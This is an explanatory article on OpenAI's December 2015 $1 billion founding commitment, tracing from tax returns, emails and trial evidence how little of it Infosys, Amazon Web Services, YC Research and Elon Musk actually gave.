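# Infosys, Amazon Web Services and YC Research as Founding Sponsors of OpenAI, 2015

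## What the December 2015 announcement said about money

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit artificial intelligence laboratory. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI (2015) announced the lab on 11 December in a blog post, *Introducing OpenAI* (the launch post), signed by Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director. They named six people and three organisations as donors and wrote that these founding sponsors had together committed $1 billion. The nonprofit received much less than that. OpenAI (2024) reported in a March 2024 blog post that it had received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else.

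The six people were Altman, Brockman, Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Infosys was India's second-largest information technology services company, and its chief executive, Vishal Sikka, also became an adviser to OpenAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) was Amazon's cloud computing arm, which rents out computing power over the internet. YC Research was Y Combinator's nonprofit research division. The Verge (2024) reported that OpenAI had started there under the name YC AI.

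### The two funding sentences

The founders discussed money in only two sentences, near the end of the post. In the first, they listed the nine donors, people before organisations, and wrote that all of them "are donating to support OpenAI". This wording shows that the nine were giving rather than buying a stake, but the founders did not specify whether the donations were cash, computing or something else, or when they would be made.

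The second sentence begins, "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion". This is one sum for nine donors, with no breakdown. The wording would fit nine equal shares of about $111 million, or one donor promising nearly all of it while the others promised a token amount or some server time. "Committed" describes a promise, and the founders attached no dates or conditions to it and mentioned no signed agreement.

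The announcement qualified the $1 billion figure by adding that OpenAI expected to "only spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". Since this describes the lab's spending, the donors may have already paid the full sum, or they may have planned to pay as the bills came in. A later email suggests the second. On 25 February 2016, eleven weeks after the launch, Altman emailed Musk to ask whether he could give $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails, an online archive of messages from technology lawsuits. A lab with $1 billion in the bank would hardly have needed to ask. The request came to $60 million, or 6 percent of the announced sum, which roughly fits the description of a "tiny fraction".

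*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's post on the Future of Life Institute's website the day it was published. The two sentences about funding match OpenAI's current page word for word, though the copy includes the word "safely" in a sentence about distributing AI and the current page does not.

### Promises, gifts and investments

Much of the later confusion comes from similar terms. Suppose a company promises a new laboratory $10 million. Over the following years it pays $2 million in cash, lets the lab use $1 million worth of its computers, and then stops.

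The *commitment* is $10 million. A commitment is a statement that someone will give money, such as a signed pledge with payment dates or a line in an email, and it may or may not be binding. The amount committed stays the same even if the payments stop.

A *contribution* is money or property that the nonprofit has received and reported as a gift. The $2 million in cash qualifies. The computing is an *in-kind gift*, meaning goods or services in place of cash, and is harder to count. The company will probably value it at list price, though lending machines that would otherwise stand idle may have cost it little. If the lab's accounts leave out donated services, they will show $2 million while the company reports $3 million, and both figures can be accurate. It would be wrong to write that the company "donated $10 million", since $7 million of that never arrived.

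An *investment* is money put in for a share of ownership or of future profits. If the company had received stock for its $2 million, none of that money would have been a gift, but OpenAI had no stock to sell in 2015. In its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described how its founders later considered a new structure so that supporters could invest as well as donate. Musk blurred this distinction in October 2022, when he texted Altman that he had provided "almost all of the seed, A and most of B round funding", as quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. Those terms refer to successive rounds in which a startup sells shares, whereas Musk had made donations.

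The last term, *fiscal sponsor*, means an existing charity that accepts donations for a project that does not yet have its own tax-exempt status. If the company sends its $2 million to such a charity, which passes the money to the lab, the company has still given $2 million, but the lab's records may show the charity as the source. Anyone who adds the company's gifts to the charity's will then count the same $2 million twice. The distinction also matters legally. In its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had not himself made the cash donations behind his claim, addressed his noncash contributions under a separate heading, and cited a handbook on fiscal sponsorship.

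### Where the $1 billion came from

When Altman first proposed an AI lab to Musk, in May and June 2015, he described a team of seven to ten people and a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, but gave no budget. In October, he suggested starting with a $100 million commitment, in an email that became an exhibit at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) paraphrases the email as asking Musk for the $100 million and another $30 million over five years. That does not fit well with OpenAI's 2024 account, in which $100 million was the total that Altman and Brockman planned to raise. OpenAI's account fits better with what Musk wrote a month after Altman's email, which treated $100 million as the size of the whole project.

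The other potential donors Altman discussed in October were Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. He hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" but thought Zuckerberg was unlikely to give because Facebook had its own AI lab. Neither was among the nine funders in December. Musk replied about control of the lab, saying he did not want to fund something that then went in the wrong direction.

The decisive exchange took place on 22 November 2015, after Brockman had sent Musk an early draft of the announcement. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange in full. Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He thought they should say they were starting with "a $1B funding commitment". He added "This is real" and promised to cover whatever the others did not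 provide.

In this message, Musk chose the number for how it would sound and proposed it as something to say, but he also insisted that it was genuine and put his own fortune behind it. When OpenAI published the passage in March 2024, it replaced "This is real" with an ellipsis. Fortune (2024), carrying a Bloomberg report on the dispute, printed the sentence. Without those three words, the email looks more like advice on publicity and less like a promise.

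Musk promised to cover whatever part of the $1 billion other donors did not give. If they gave $300 million, he would owe $700 million, and if they gave nothing, he would owe all of it. This guarantee meant the founders could announce $1 billion without having settled a figure with anyone else.

There is no sign that OpenAI's founders had settled on a sum with the three organisations. The 2015 messages in the compilation give no figure for AWS, Infosys or YC Research, and they never mention Amazon or Infosys. They often mention Y Combinator, but as a host. Brockman was sending recruits job offers on behalf of YC Research, with a salary of $175,000 and, in a separate letter, a 0.25 percent interest in each group of startups that Y Combinator backed while they were there. Altman suggested that the lab share a building with the accelerator and use its lawyers. This support had value, but nobody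 in the emails put a total on it. On 20 November Musk had objected that the lab should be "independent from (but supported by) YC", which probably explains why YC Research, once the lab's intended home, ended up as one of several listed donors.

This silence is limited evidence because the released emails are a selection, mostly from correspondence that included Musk, and at least one conversation with a corporate donor took place outside it. Sikka wrote at the time that Altman had brought him the proposal and asked whether he would accept a venture "untethered" from its funders. If they also discussed an amount, any record of it would probably be outside the released emails.

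The billion-dollar figure was meant to impress potential recruits. On 8 December, while Musk and Altman were trading drafts of the opening paragraphs, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The lab was competing for researchers with Google, Facebook and Google's subsidiary DeepMind, and on the morning of the launch Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers". A commitment of that size gave hesitant recruits reason to expect that the lab would still be paying salaries in a few years.

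### How the claim changed in the retelling

Within hours of the launch, press coverage was describing the commitment differently. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote in Fortune that several technology giants had joined together to "invest $1 billion", then that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of "the $1 billion donated". The article thus described the commitment first as an investment and then as a completed gift. Five days later, Higginbotham (2015) used "committed" again in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*, which credited the $1 billion to Musk and "fellow tech kingpins".

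SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) went further by describing the money as spent, although the founders had said they would not spend it for years. Its reporter also wrote that the lab was starting out "with $1 billion in donations" from five individuals, omitting Brockman and all three organisations.

In India, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence is for all* appeared on 15 December under a headline that quoted Sikka, with the subheading "Commits $1 billion for OpenAI". The subheading's implied subject is Sikka, or Infosys through him. A reader who saw only the headline and subheading would have believed that Infosys had promised the entire sum. The article itself quotes the launch post correctly, including the total, so a careful reader could correct that impression.

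A decade later, Bloomberg attributed the $1 billion commitment to Musk alone. Its report on his trial testimony, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), said that OpenAI had announced at its launch that Musk was committed to donating as much as $1 billion. The launch post did not say this, and named Musk as one of nine donors. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) referred to "the $1 billio​n he initially pledged". This is a more accurate description of his private email, but it omits that he offered to cover what others did not provide.

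The reporters had some excuse, because OpenAI was by then telling much the same story. In its 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI alleged that Musk had "pledged $1 billion in donations" and never honoured the pledge. In the same document, it also quoted his offer to cover the shortfall, which is a smaller promise unless everybody else gives nothing. OpenAI had an obvious interest in attributing the whole commitment to Musk when it was suing him, just as it had an obvious interest in naming many backers in 2015, when it was trying to attract recruits.

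### The later sponsor page

OpenAI later kept a list of sponsors on its website, and a PDF from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy contains a copy of the page. The copy is undated but probably comes from the second half of 2017, because it gives the staff as 60, and Sutskever put the headcount at 55 in July 2017 and wanted 80 by the following January. The page lists the same six people, followed by links to YC Research, Infosys, Microsoft and AWS. OpenAI gave no amounts and no longer mentioned a total.

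Microsoft was the newcomer, and the emails suggest how it became involved. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk a non-binding term sheet under which OpenAI would pay Microsoft $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million over three years. Musk disliked a clause that obliged OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, and within days Microsoft was willing to drop it. Under the definitions above, such an arrangement is a sale at a steep discount, and only the $50 million difference, measured at list prices, resembles an in-kind gift.

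On the page, OpenAI listed 19 companies that had donated the use of their products, including GitHub and Nvidia, under a separate heading, "Product access". It listed AWS and Microsoft with the sponsors, next to people who had given cash, although computing was what both had to offer a research lab. A place on the sponsor list therefore does not show that an organisation had paid OpenAI anything.

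## What Infosys, Amazon Web Services and YC Research gave

OpenAI's tax return for 2016, the lab's first full year, rules out direct cash gifts from any of the three organisations that year. US tax-exempt organisations file an annual public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit returns, OpenAI reported contributions of $13,784,637 for 2016. Of this, $3,784,637 was a loan from Altman, with interest, that he had forgiven. YC Org, a charity that Altman also ran, reported giving OpenAI exactly $10 million that year, which accounts for the rest.

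The returns do not fully show what each organisation gave, because the public versions omit donors' names and Form 990 leaves out donated services such as cloud computing. The figures for the three organisations therefore vary in quality. Some come from filings, one is a former chief executive's recollection, and others are repeated without a source, but none comes from sworn testimony.

### Infosys

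Vishal Sikka, who brought Infosys into OpenAI, ran the company from August 2014 to August 2017 and was its first chief executive who was not a founder. He advised OpenAI but had no vote. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, lists only Altman, Musk, Chris Clark and Jonathan Levy as directors and officers. A big enough donor could get a board seat. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million gift in 2017, and its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI*, a May 2023 investigation of the nonprofit's funding.

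In 2015 Sikka presented the gift as support for AI that would be "for all". In February 2026 he gave a more commercial reason, telling a conference in India, "We had to have an AI platform that we could use" (Business Today, *What did he see?*, 2026). He added that AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images, had already made the direction of AI clear. The two motives are compatible, since Infosys could have hoped to use OpenAI's technology like anyone else. OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to seek to open-source that technology where applicable.

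At the same event, Sikka gave the only figure from someone in a position to know, "$3 million or something like that". He was speaking a decade later and was vague about the dates. He said that AlexNet was two years old at the time and that he had just started at Infosys, which would both fit 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. Infosys confirmed to TechCrunch in 2023 that it had made a donation but would not give an amount, so the figure depends on Sikka's memory.

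The filings also make it unlikely that OpenAI received the money as early as he suggested. OpenAI told California that it first received assets on 7 January 2016, so a 2015 donation can only have been a promise or a payment to somebody else. All of OpenAI's cash contributions in 2016 came from YC Org. Infosys is unlikely to have paid YC Org instead, because that charity took in $16.6 million in 2016, and TechCrunch worked out that $15 million came from a single contributor, very likely Musk, and $1 million from Reid Hoffman's foundation. That leaves only about $0.6 million. YC Research is also an unlikely recipient, because its 2017 return, in the data on Siviq, implies revenue of only about $1.01 million for 2016, including $1 million from YC Org. If Infosys gave about $3 million in cash, it most likely paid in 2017 or later.

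Infosys and AWS are each also said to have given $7.5 million, but nothing in OpenAI's returns or in what the companies told TechCrunch supports this. A single gift of that size in 2017 is also implausible. OpenAI reported $33.2 million in contributions that year, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which compiles data from the returns. YC Org's grant, Open Philanthropy's first $10 million and a gift of Tesla cars account for all but about $7 million of that, too little to include a $7.5 million gift from anyone else. Infosys or AWS could still have given that much over several years, but there is no reason to think that either did.

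Infosys's $3 million donation to OpenAI bought no shares, though Indian commentators have asked whether the company missed a fortune by not holding on to a stake. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation provides that the corporation "shall not have any capital stock," so a donation of any size could not have bought shares. It also provides that no part of the corporation's assets may benefit a private person. If the lab had closed, its remaining assets would have gone to another charity or to the government.

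A donor who wanted a financial return had to wait until OpenAI had a for-profit arm and invest in it separately. Hoffman's foundation did both, giving the nonprofit $5 million in 2017 and 2018 and investing $50 million in the for-profit venture. Sikka had left Infosys by the time such an investment was possible, so if the company missed an opportunity, it did so after his departure, by not investing.

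The Tribune's *Vishal Sikka clarifies 2015 proposed investment in OpenAI amid missed opportunity debate*, a February 2026 report from the news agency ANI, says that Infosys proposed to invest up to $1 billion in 2015–16 and later withdrew. ANI's reporter named no document or witness for this, and Sikka told the agency that Infosys had given a donation. The launch post gives $1 billion as the total for all nine founding sponsors, so the story may have begun as a misreading of that post.

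### Amazon Web Services

Computing was AWS's main product and what OpenAI most needed, so a gift of it made sense for both sides. Such a gift is hard to value, however. Suppose a cloud provider gives a lab $1 million in computing credits, and the lab uses $600,000 worth before the rest expire. A paying customer of the same size might have negotiated 30 percent off the list price, so the market value of what the lab used is $420,000. A careful accountant would record that amount, although the provider can truthfully describe the gift as $1 million.

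The same gift would not count as a contribution on Form 990, because the IRS tells organisations to leave out donated services and the free use of equipment. A donated computer does count, because it is property, but free time on Amazon's computers does not. OpenAI received both kinds of help. In April 2016 Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether the lab could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, according to The Verge. TechCrunch later found a $129,000 high-performance computer among Nvidia's gifts, probably the same machine.

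The absence of an AWS gift from OpenAI's returns is therefore weak evidence that AWS gave nothing. For 2016 the lab listed one noncash gift, Altman's forgiven loan. For 2018 it listed about $5 million in shares, $600,000 in intellectual property and $14,105 in another category, which TechCrunch identified as upgrades to Tesla vehicles. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* gives these figures.

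Audited accounts are more useful here because accounting rules generally do count donated services, at fair value. OpenAI's 2018 tax return includes a reconciliation with its audited accounts, and the only difference in revenue is a $20 million pledge that the accounts had included a year earlier. If the accounts had also included donated computing, it should have appeared as a second difference. Any substantial gift of computing from AWS therefore probably came before 2018.

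The best available figure comes from TechCrunch, which found, using federal and state filings, that Amazon and Microsoft had together donated at least $800,000 in cloud computing. TechCrunch did not say how much came from each company or which document the figure came from, and neither company would say how much it gave. Amazon's share could therefore be very little of the total or nearly all of it.

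OpenAI's cloud bill was $2.3 million in 2016, $7.9 million in 2017 and $30.6 million in 2018. The $800,000 would have been a real help in the first year, when it equalled about a third of the bill, but it comes to only 2 percent of the three-year total of $40.8 million. Amazon was also selling to OpenAI while it was giving, since the lab used AWS as its cloud provider until early 2018. Amazon probably received more from OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 than it gave, because although the returns do not name the vendors, even a tenth of the $10.2 million OpenAI spent on cloud computing in those years would exceed the documented gifts from both companies.

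The founders were comparing cloud providers as early as 2016. In emails that year Altman complained about Amazon's marketing terms, and in September he sent Musk the Microsoft term sheet. The $50 million discount in it is more than sixty times the $800,000 that TechCrunch could document. Such a discount would not appear as a contribution on Form 990 either, so the returns are a poor measure of how much discounted computing OpenAI obtained. The emails suggest that AWS's founding sponsorship did not secure OpenAI's business for the long term.

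In February 2018 OpenAI switched from Amazon's cloud to Google's and agreed to spend at least $63 million there over two years, about six times its entire cloud bill for 2016 and 2017. It had spent that money by the summer of 2019. That July Microsoft invested around $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit company. About half of it was credits for Microsoft's own cloud, according to TechCrunch, so Microsoft got its financial stake partly in exchange for computing, which AWS had once given away.

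Amazon bought a stake in OpenAI much later. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (27 February 2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon. The money was for the for-profit company, valued at $730 billion before the new investment. If Amazon paid the full amount at that valuation, it would own roughly 6 percent.

OpenAI announced Amazon's $50 billion investment in 2026 as a single figure, without separating cash already paid from money that depended on later conditions. The announcement is evidence that Amazon agreed to invest, but it doesn't show that OpenAI received the full amount that day. The investment is also separate from what AWS gave as a founding sponsor, because the money came from AWS's parent company, went to a business that did not exist in 2015, and bought shares.

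### YC Research

Y Combinator set up YC Research for work that was poorly suited to startups. Y Combinator's *YC Research* describes it as a lab for questions that are very open-ended, need a very long time horizon, or concern technology that no single company should own. Its projects later included a study of basic income and research on new ways of using computers. YC Research changed its name to Open Research Lab in early 2020, according to Impala's *Open Research Lab*, so later records do not always use the name in the launch post.

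TechCrunch concluded from the tax filings that YC Research "never gave a single dollar" to OpenAI. Some people online claim instead that OpenAI's returns list YC Research as a contributor. Schedule B of Form 990 lists contributors, but the public data for OpenAI's 2016 return has "RESTRICTED" in place of their names, so nobody could have learned from that schedule that YC Research was a donor.

YC Research gave OpenAI no cash in 2016 or 2017. According to OpenAI's own figures, YC Org's grant and Altman's loan made up all of its contributions in 2016. Charities must name the US organisations to which they make substantial grants, and for 2017 YC Research reported only a $500,000 grant to the healthcare charity Watsi. TechCrunch's review, which ran through 2021, found no later cash contributions from YC Research.

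The mistaken claim may come from another part of the returns, where organisations report what related organisations paid their staff. Chris Clark worked for both labs. OpenAI's 2017 return lists his pay as $187,500 from OpenAI and $150,000 from related organisations, while YC Research's return lists $150,000 from YC Research and $187,500 from related organisations. Pay for the general counsel, David Lansky, is reported in the same way. The two labs were closely connected and shared senior staff, but this does not make either one a donor to the other.

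YC Research was poorly placed to give money. It owed $3.9 million more than it owned at the end of 2016, and $5.2 million more at the end of 2017. It relied on loans from its own officers or directors, which reached $6 million. It did provide practical help at the start, such as the job offers that Brockman sent in its name, but the value of that help does not appear in any filing.

### How YC Org passed money to OpenAI

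YC Org, which did send OpenAI a great deal of money, is easy to confuse with YC Research. It was a separate charity with no employees that existed to make grants to other charities. Altman was its chief executive and Clark its treasurer. Both men were also directors of OpenAI and YC Research, so their names appear on all three organizations' returns.

OpenAI needed an intermediary because it did not yet have its own tax exemption. It incorporated on 8 December 2015 but applied to the IRS only on 1 September 2016, and the exemption letter is dated 3 November. Until then, donors could not be sure their gifts would be tax-deductible, and a private foundation such as Musk's would have had extra duties to supervise how the lab spent its money. An OpenAI spokesperson later blamed a delay in establishing the lab's status with the IRS, but by OpenAI's own dates, the lab took almost nine months to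 apply and the IRS took nine weeks to grant the exemption.

Altman's loan helped cover the lab's costs in the meantime. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported that the exemption application listed a $10 million loan from him, but the 2016 return shows an original principal of $3.75 million. Perhaps he had agreed to lend more than the lab needed.

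YC Org supplied the rest by acting as fiscal sponsor, in these steps:

1. A donor gave money to YC Org, which already operated as a charity. The Musk Foundation gave it $10 million in 2016.
2. YC Org recorded the money as its own contribution income.
3. YC Org made a cash grant to OpenAI for "general support" and reported it on its own return.
4. OpenAI recorded the grant as a contribution, and reported back to YC Org on how it used the money.

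The table shows the sums for both years, from YC Org's returns for 2016 and 2017 on Siviq.

| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions YC Org received | $16,563,493 | $16,103,500 |
| Grants to OpenAI | $10,000,000 | $16,028,500 |
| Grants to YC Research | $1,000,000 | $5,527,500 |
| YC Org's cash at year end | $5,505,827 | $11,331 |

YC Org held $5.5 million in cash at the end of 2016. By the end of 2017, it had paid out nearly all of that, along with everything it had received since. Its 2017 grant made up almost half of the contributions OpenAI received that year.

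The pending exemption explains only the 2016 grant. By 2017 OpenAI could accept tax-deductible gifts directly, so it no longer strictly needed YC Org as a fiscal sponsor. Some of the 2017 money was probably left over from gifts made the year before. Other donors may have kept giving through YC Org because the arrangement worked.

None of the $26 million came from YC Research, which itself received $6.5 million in grants from YC Org over the two years and appears directly below OpenAI in both lists of grantees. Crediting YC Org as the donor would also be misleading, because people and foundations gave the money through it.

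## How much of the $1 billion arrived

OpenAI's nonprofit had received $133.2 million in contributions by the end of 2021, about 13 percent of the announced $1 billion. The total comes from one line of its annual Form 990 returns, which ProPublica compiles.

| Year | Contributions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,784,637 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47,013,192 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96,930,989 |
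| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130,510,989 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $133,172,450 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $133,175,516 |

Of the $138.2 million contributed through 2024, $130.5 million had arrived by the end of 2019. OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019, and from then on wealthy supporters could invest instead of donating. Contributions rose again in 2023, to $5.0 million.

Much of this came from people and foundations that had no part in the launch. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced several new donors, including Gabe Newell of the games company Valve and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Another $30 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages donor-advised funds, and the public filings do not identify the person who gave it. The nine founding sponsors therefore paid well under $133 million.

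### Elon Musk's share

Musk's own estimate of his giving fell by more than half in three years. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million (Fortune, 2023), and two months later he told CNBC that it was "on the order of $50 million". His lawyer later put it at about $45 million (Fortune, 2025). Varona (2025) gave a figure of over $44 million in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. At the 2026 trial, Bloomberg reported, Musk testified to $38 million "in strict monetary terms". OpenAI had said only that he gave less than $45 million in a 2024 statement, but it now uses $38 million too, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

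In 2023, TechCrunch reporters searched public filings for Musk's payments and could trace only about $15 million. They then subtracted the $75.8 million they could attribute to other donors from the $133.2 million total. The remaining $57.4 million is the most Musk could have given, which rules out $100 million. His actual contribution may have been lower, because the reporters counted as his all the money whose source they could not find, including anything from Infosys, Brockman, Livingston or Thiel.

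The lawsuit produced a much better record. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), in *Law*, described a summary of about 60 donations that Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, went through on the witness stand. The January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) divides the roughly $38 million into gifts of $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million for office rent. Eight quarterly gifts would come to $40 million, more than the total, so Musk must have skipped some. He paid the first one late because, as Birchall complained in a 2016 email, OpenAI had no entity that could accept it. He made the last in May 2017.

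Five quarterly gifts from Musk, totaling $25 million, are consistent with the evidence, and the rent brings the sum to $37.7 million. YC Org's accounts support this, since the charity passed $26.03 million to OpenAI over two years, almost exactly Musk's $25 million plus $1 million from Reid Hoffman's foundation. TechCrunch's figure of $15 million was therefore accurate but incomplete, because it left out the rent and the $10 million that Musk gave through YC Org in 2017.

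The rent was hard to trace because Musk paid much of it through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately but can then only recommend where the money should go, because the charity running the fund now owns it. When the fund makes a grant, that charity appears as the donor. TechCrunch found that Musk's foundation had put $18.7 million into Fidelity's charitable fund in 2017 and 2018, and that Fidelity's fund had given OpenAI $7.8 million from 2018 to 2020. But the fund has many donors, and nothing public connected the two. The trial exhibits connected them, with records of monthly payments from 2017 to 2020 that The Verge thought likely to include the lease. According to the ruling, neither side could identify a case in which a fund or YC Org had failed to pass Musk's money on. It makes sense to count the money as his, regardless of who legally owned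 it before it reached OpenAI.

Rent is less clearly a gift than cash, though, because Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, shared the building. In January 2019 he offered $1.25 million towards Neuralink's share of the previous two years' expenses. He also disputed a smaller item, testifying that he had given four Teslas to individual employees, although both sides had already agreed in writing that the cars were a gift to OpenAI.

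The remaining gap, between $38 million and the earlier $44–45 million, has no public explanation. The earlier figure may include money Musk never sent. In August 2017 Birchall put the year's giving at $16 million, but two quarterly gifts and the rent to that point come to only about $11.5 million. The difference is close to the size of one quarterly gift, and Birchall was holding one back that month.

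Musk, the largest identified donor, gave $38 million. That was about 29 percent of what the nonprofit had received by the end of 2021, but less than 4 percent of the $1 billion.

### The other five people

The only gift from Altman in the returns is a loan he forgave, worth $3.8 million with interest. He testified that he had also given early employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that", Bloomberg reported. Those interests helped OpenAI recruit, but they do not count as contributions to it because they went to the employees personally.

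Hoffman probably gave about $11 million. TechCrunch reported a $5 million donation "in 2017 and 2018", which could mean $5 million altogether or $5 million each year. The gifts listed in its article add up to its total of $75.8 million only if he gave $5 million each year. In that case, his foundation gave $10 million directly, on top of the $1 million that went through YC Org.

How much Brockman or Livingston gave, if anything, is not public, and OpenAI would not disclose it. There is no record of Thiel giving anything. The closest is a $100,000 gift in 2018 from a donor-advised fund popular with conservatives and libertarians, which could have come from any of the fund's donors. None of the three can have given much through YC Org, because Musk and Hoffman account for all but about $30,000 of what it passed on. They could still have given anonymously, through a donor-advised fund or directly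 to OpenAI.

### The three organisations together

Adding the best available figures for Infosys, AWS and YC Research gives a very small share:

- Infosys: about $3 million
- AWS: $0.8 million, a minimum that also includes Microsoft's gifts
- YC Research: nothing confirmed

The sum is $3.8 million. Dividing by $133.2 million gives 2.9 percent of receipts, and dividing by $1 billion gives 0.4 percent of the pledge. (The $133.2 million excludes donated cloud computing, but adding it to the receipts does not change the result.)

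If Sikka's recollection of the Infosys gift was off by $1 million either way, the gift's share of receipts would change by less than one percentage point. The date is harder to establish, because $5 million from Hoffman and $2 million in rent from Musk would account for the roughly $7 million of 2017 contributions that had no obvious source. If Infosys gave $3 million in cash, it more likely paid in 2018 or later.

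The AWS figure is the least certain of the three, because AWS may have given less than that joint minimum or much more. The Verge's coverage of Altman's testimony, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, lists AWS among the major donors in 2018 but gives no amount. Donated computing would not have counted towards the $49.9 million on that year's tax return, so AWS may have given something else, or the list may have used a looser definition of a donor. An extra $10 million from AWS would raise the three organisations' share to about 10 percent of receipts, but only 1.4 percent of the pledge.

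The zero for YC Research is the firmest of the three figures, though it covers only cash.

The founding sponsors' identifiable gifts, including those from Musk, Altman and Hoffman, total about $57 million, or 6 percent of $1 billion. The sponsors could have given at most $103 million, which is all the money that did not come from Open Philanthropy.

### Did the sponsors break a promise?

In its 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI accused Musk of failing to honour a $1 billion pledge, saying he had come "not even close". Such an accusation holds against Musk, or any other sponsor, only if the sponsor promised a definite sum, the sum fell due, and the sponsor did not pay it.

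Nobody disputes that most of the $1 billion never arrived. It is less clear whether anyone had promised a definite amount. No breakdown of the total is known, so Infosys, AWS and YC Research might each have promised a small sum and paid it in full. The case that Musk fell short of a promise is much stronger. He had privately offered to cover whatever the others did not provide, and he conceded at trial that he had said he would commit "up to a billion dollars", according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). However, "up to" sets a maximum, and the amount he owed under the original offer depended on what everyone else gave.

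Accounting rules offer a partial check on how firm the commitment was. A charity counts an unconditional promise to give as revenue when it receives the promise, even if the cash comes later. It counts a conditional promise only once the donor's condition has been met, and it does not count a loose statement of intent. *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, part of OpenAI's 2018 return, describes a $20 million donation that was pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. OpenAI recorded the money in its 2017 financial statements but reported it on its 2018 tax return. Moving the $20 million back a year would raise the 2017 return's figure from $33.2 million to $53.2 million and lower the 2018 figure from $49.9 million to $29.9 million.

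OpenAI did not name the donor, but it may have been Open Philanthropy, which promised $30 million in 2017 and paid $10 million that year, leaving $20 million. TechCrunch dated the last $10 million to 2019, but that gift plus the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $30 million would exceed the $33.6 million that OpenAI reported for 2019. The figures fit if Open Philanthropy finished paying in 2018.

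OpenAI almost certainly never recorded the founding $1 billion in the same way. If it had, its accounts would have shown the full pledge as revenue at the start, and each later payment from a sponsor would have reduced the amount owed instead of counting as new revenue. The 2018 return would then have needed to explain a difference from the accounts for every payment a founding sponsor made that year, including Hoffman's, but the $20 million pledge was the only difference in revenue. The nonprofit's net assets at the end of 2018, after an adjustment for the audited accounts, were $2.2 million, too little to include hundreds of millions in unpaid pledges. OpenAI evidently did not treat the announcement as an unconditional promise, which weakens any claim that the sponsors owed a legal debt, though they could still have broken their word.

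The launch post gave no date for payment, and the only known schedule comes from February 2016. That month, Altman told Musk that the lab would need more than he had originally budgeted, because of salaries and the speed at which Musk wanted to grow. According to The Verge's list of exhibits, the resulting plan was for Musk to give $20 million a year, Altman $10 million and other donors $5 million, for three years. Even this larger budget came to only $35 million a year, or $105 million in all, about a tenth of the $1 billion OpenAI had announced.

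The total for 2016 to 2018 was $96.9 million, or 92 percent of the plan. The money came from very different sources than Altman and Musk had agreed on. The figures for Musk and other donors are estimates because they depend on how much rent Musk had paid by the end of 2018.

| | Planned, 2016–2018 | Received, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | $60 million | about $31 million |
| Altman | $30 million | $3.8 million |
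| Other donors | $15 million | about $62 million |
| Total | $105 million | $96.9 million |

This plan supports the "broken promise" argument better than the launch post does, because Musk agreed to a specific amount over a specific period. At $5 million a quarter, that amount would have taken twelve payments, and he made five. Altman fell further short in proportion, and other donors gave about four times what the plan had assigned to them.

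Musk's defence is that he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, but the sequence of events only partly supports him. In August 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and how much of it he would control, Birchall told him that he had "held off" on the quarterly $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes. He told his co-founders only on 20 September, when he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman and Brockman then assured him they wanted to keep the nonprofit, but the quarterly gifts did not resume. Musk had some reason for distrust, since Brockman wrote privately that November that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit".

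Musk kept paying the rent until September 2020. He testified that he gave more than $10 million after receiving those assurances, according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*, and the rent accounts for roughly that much.

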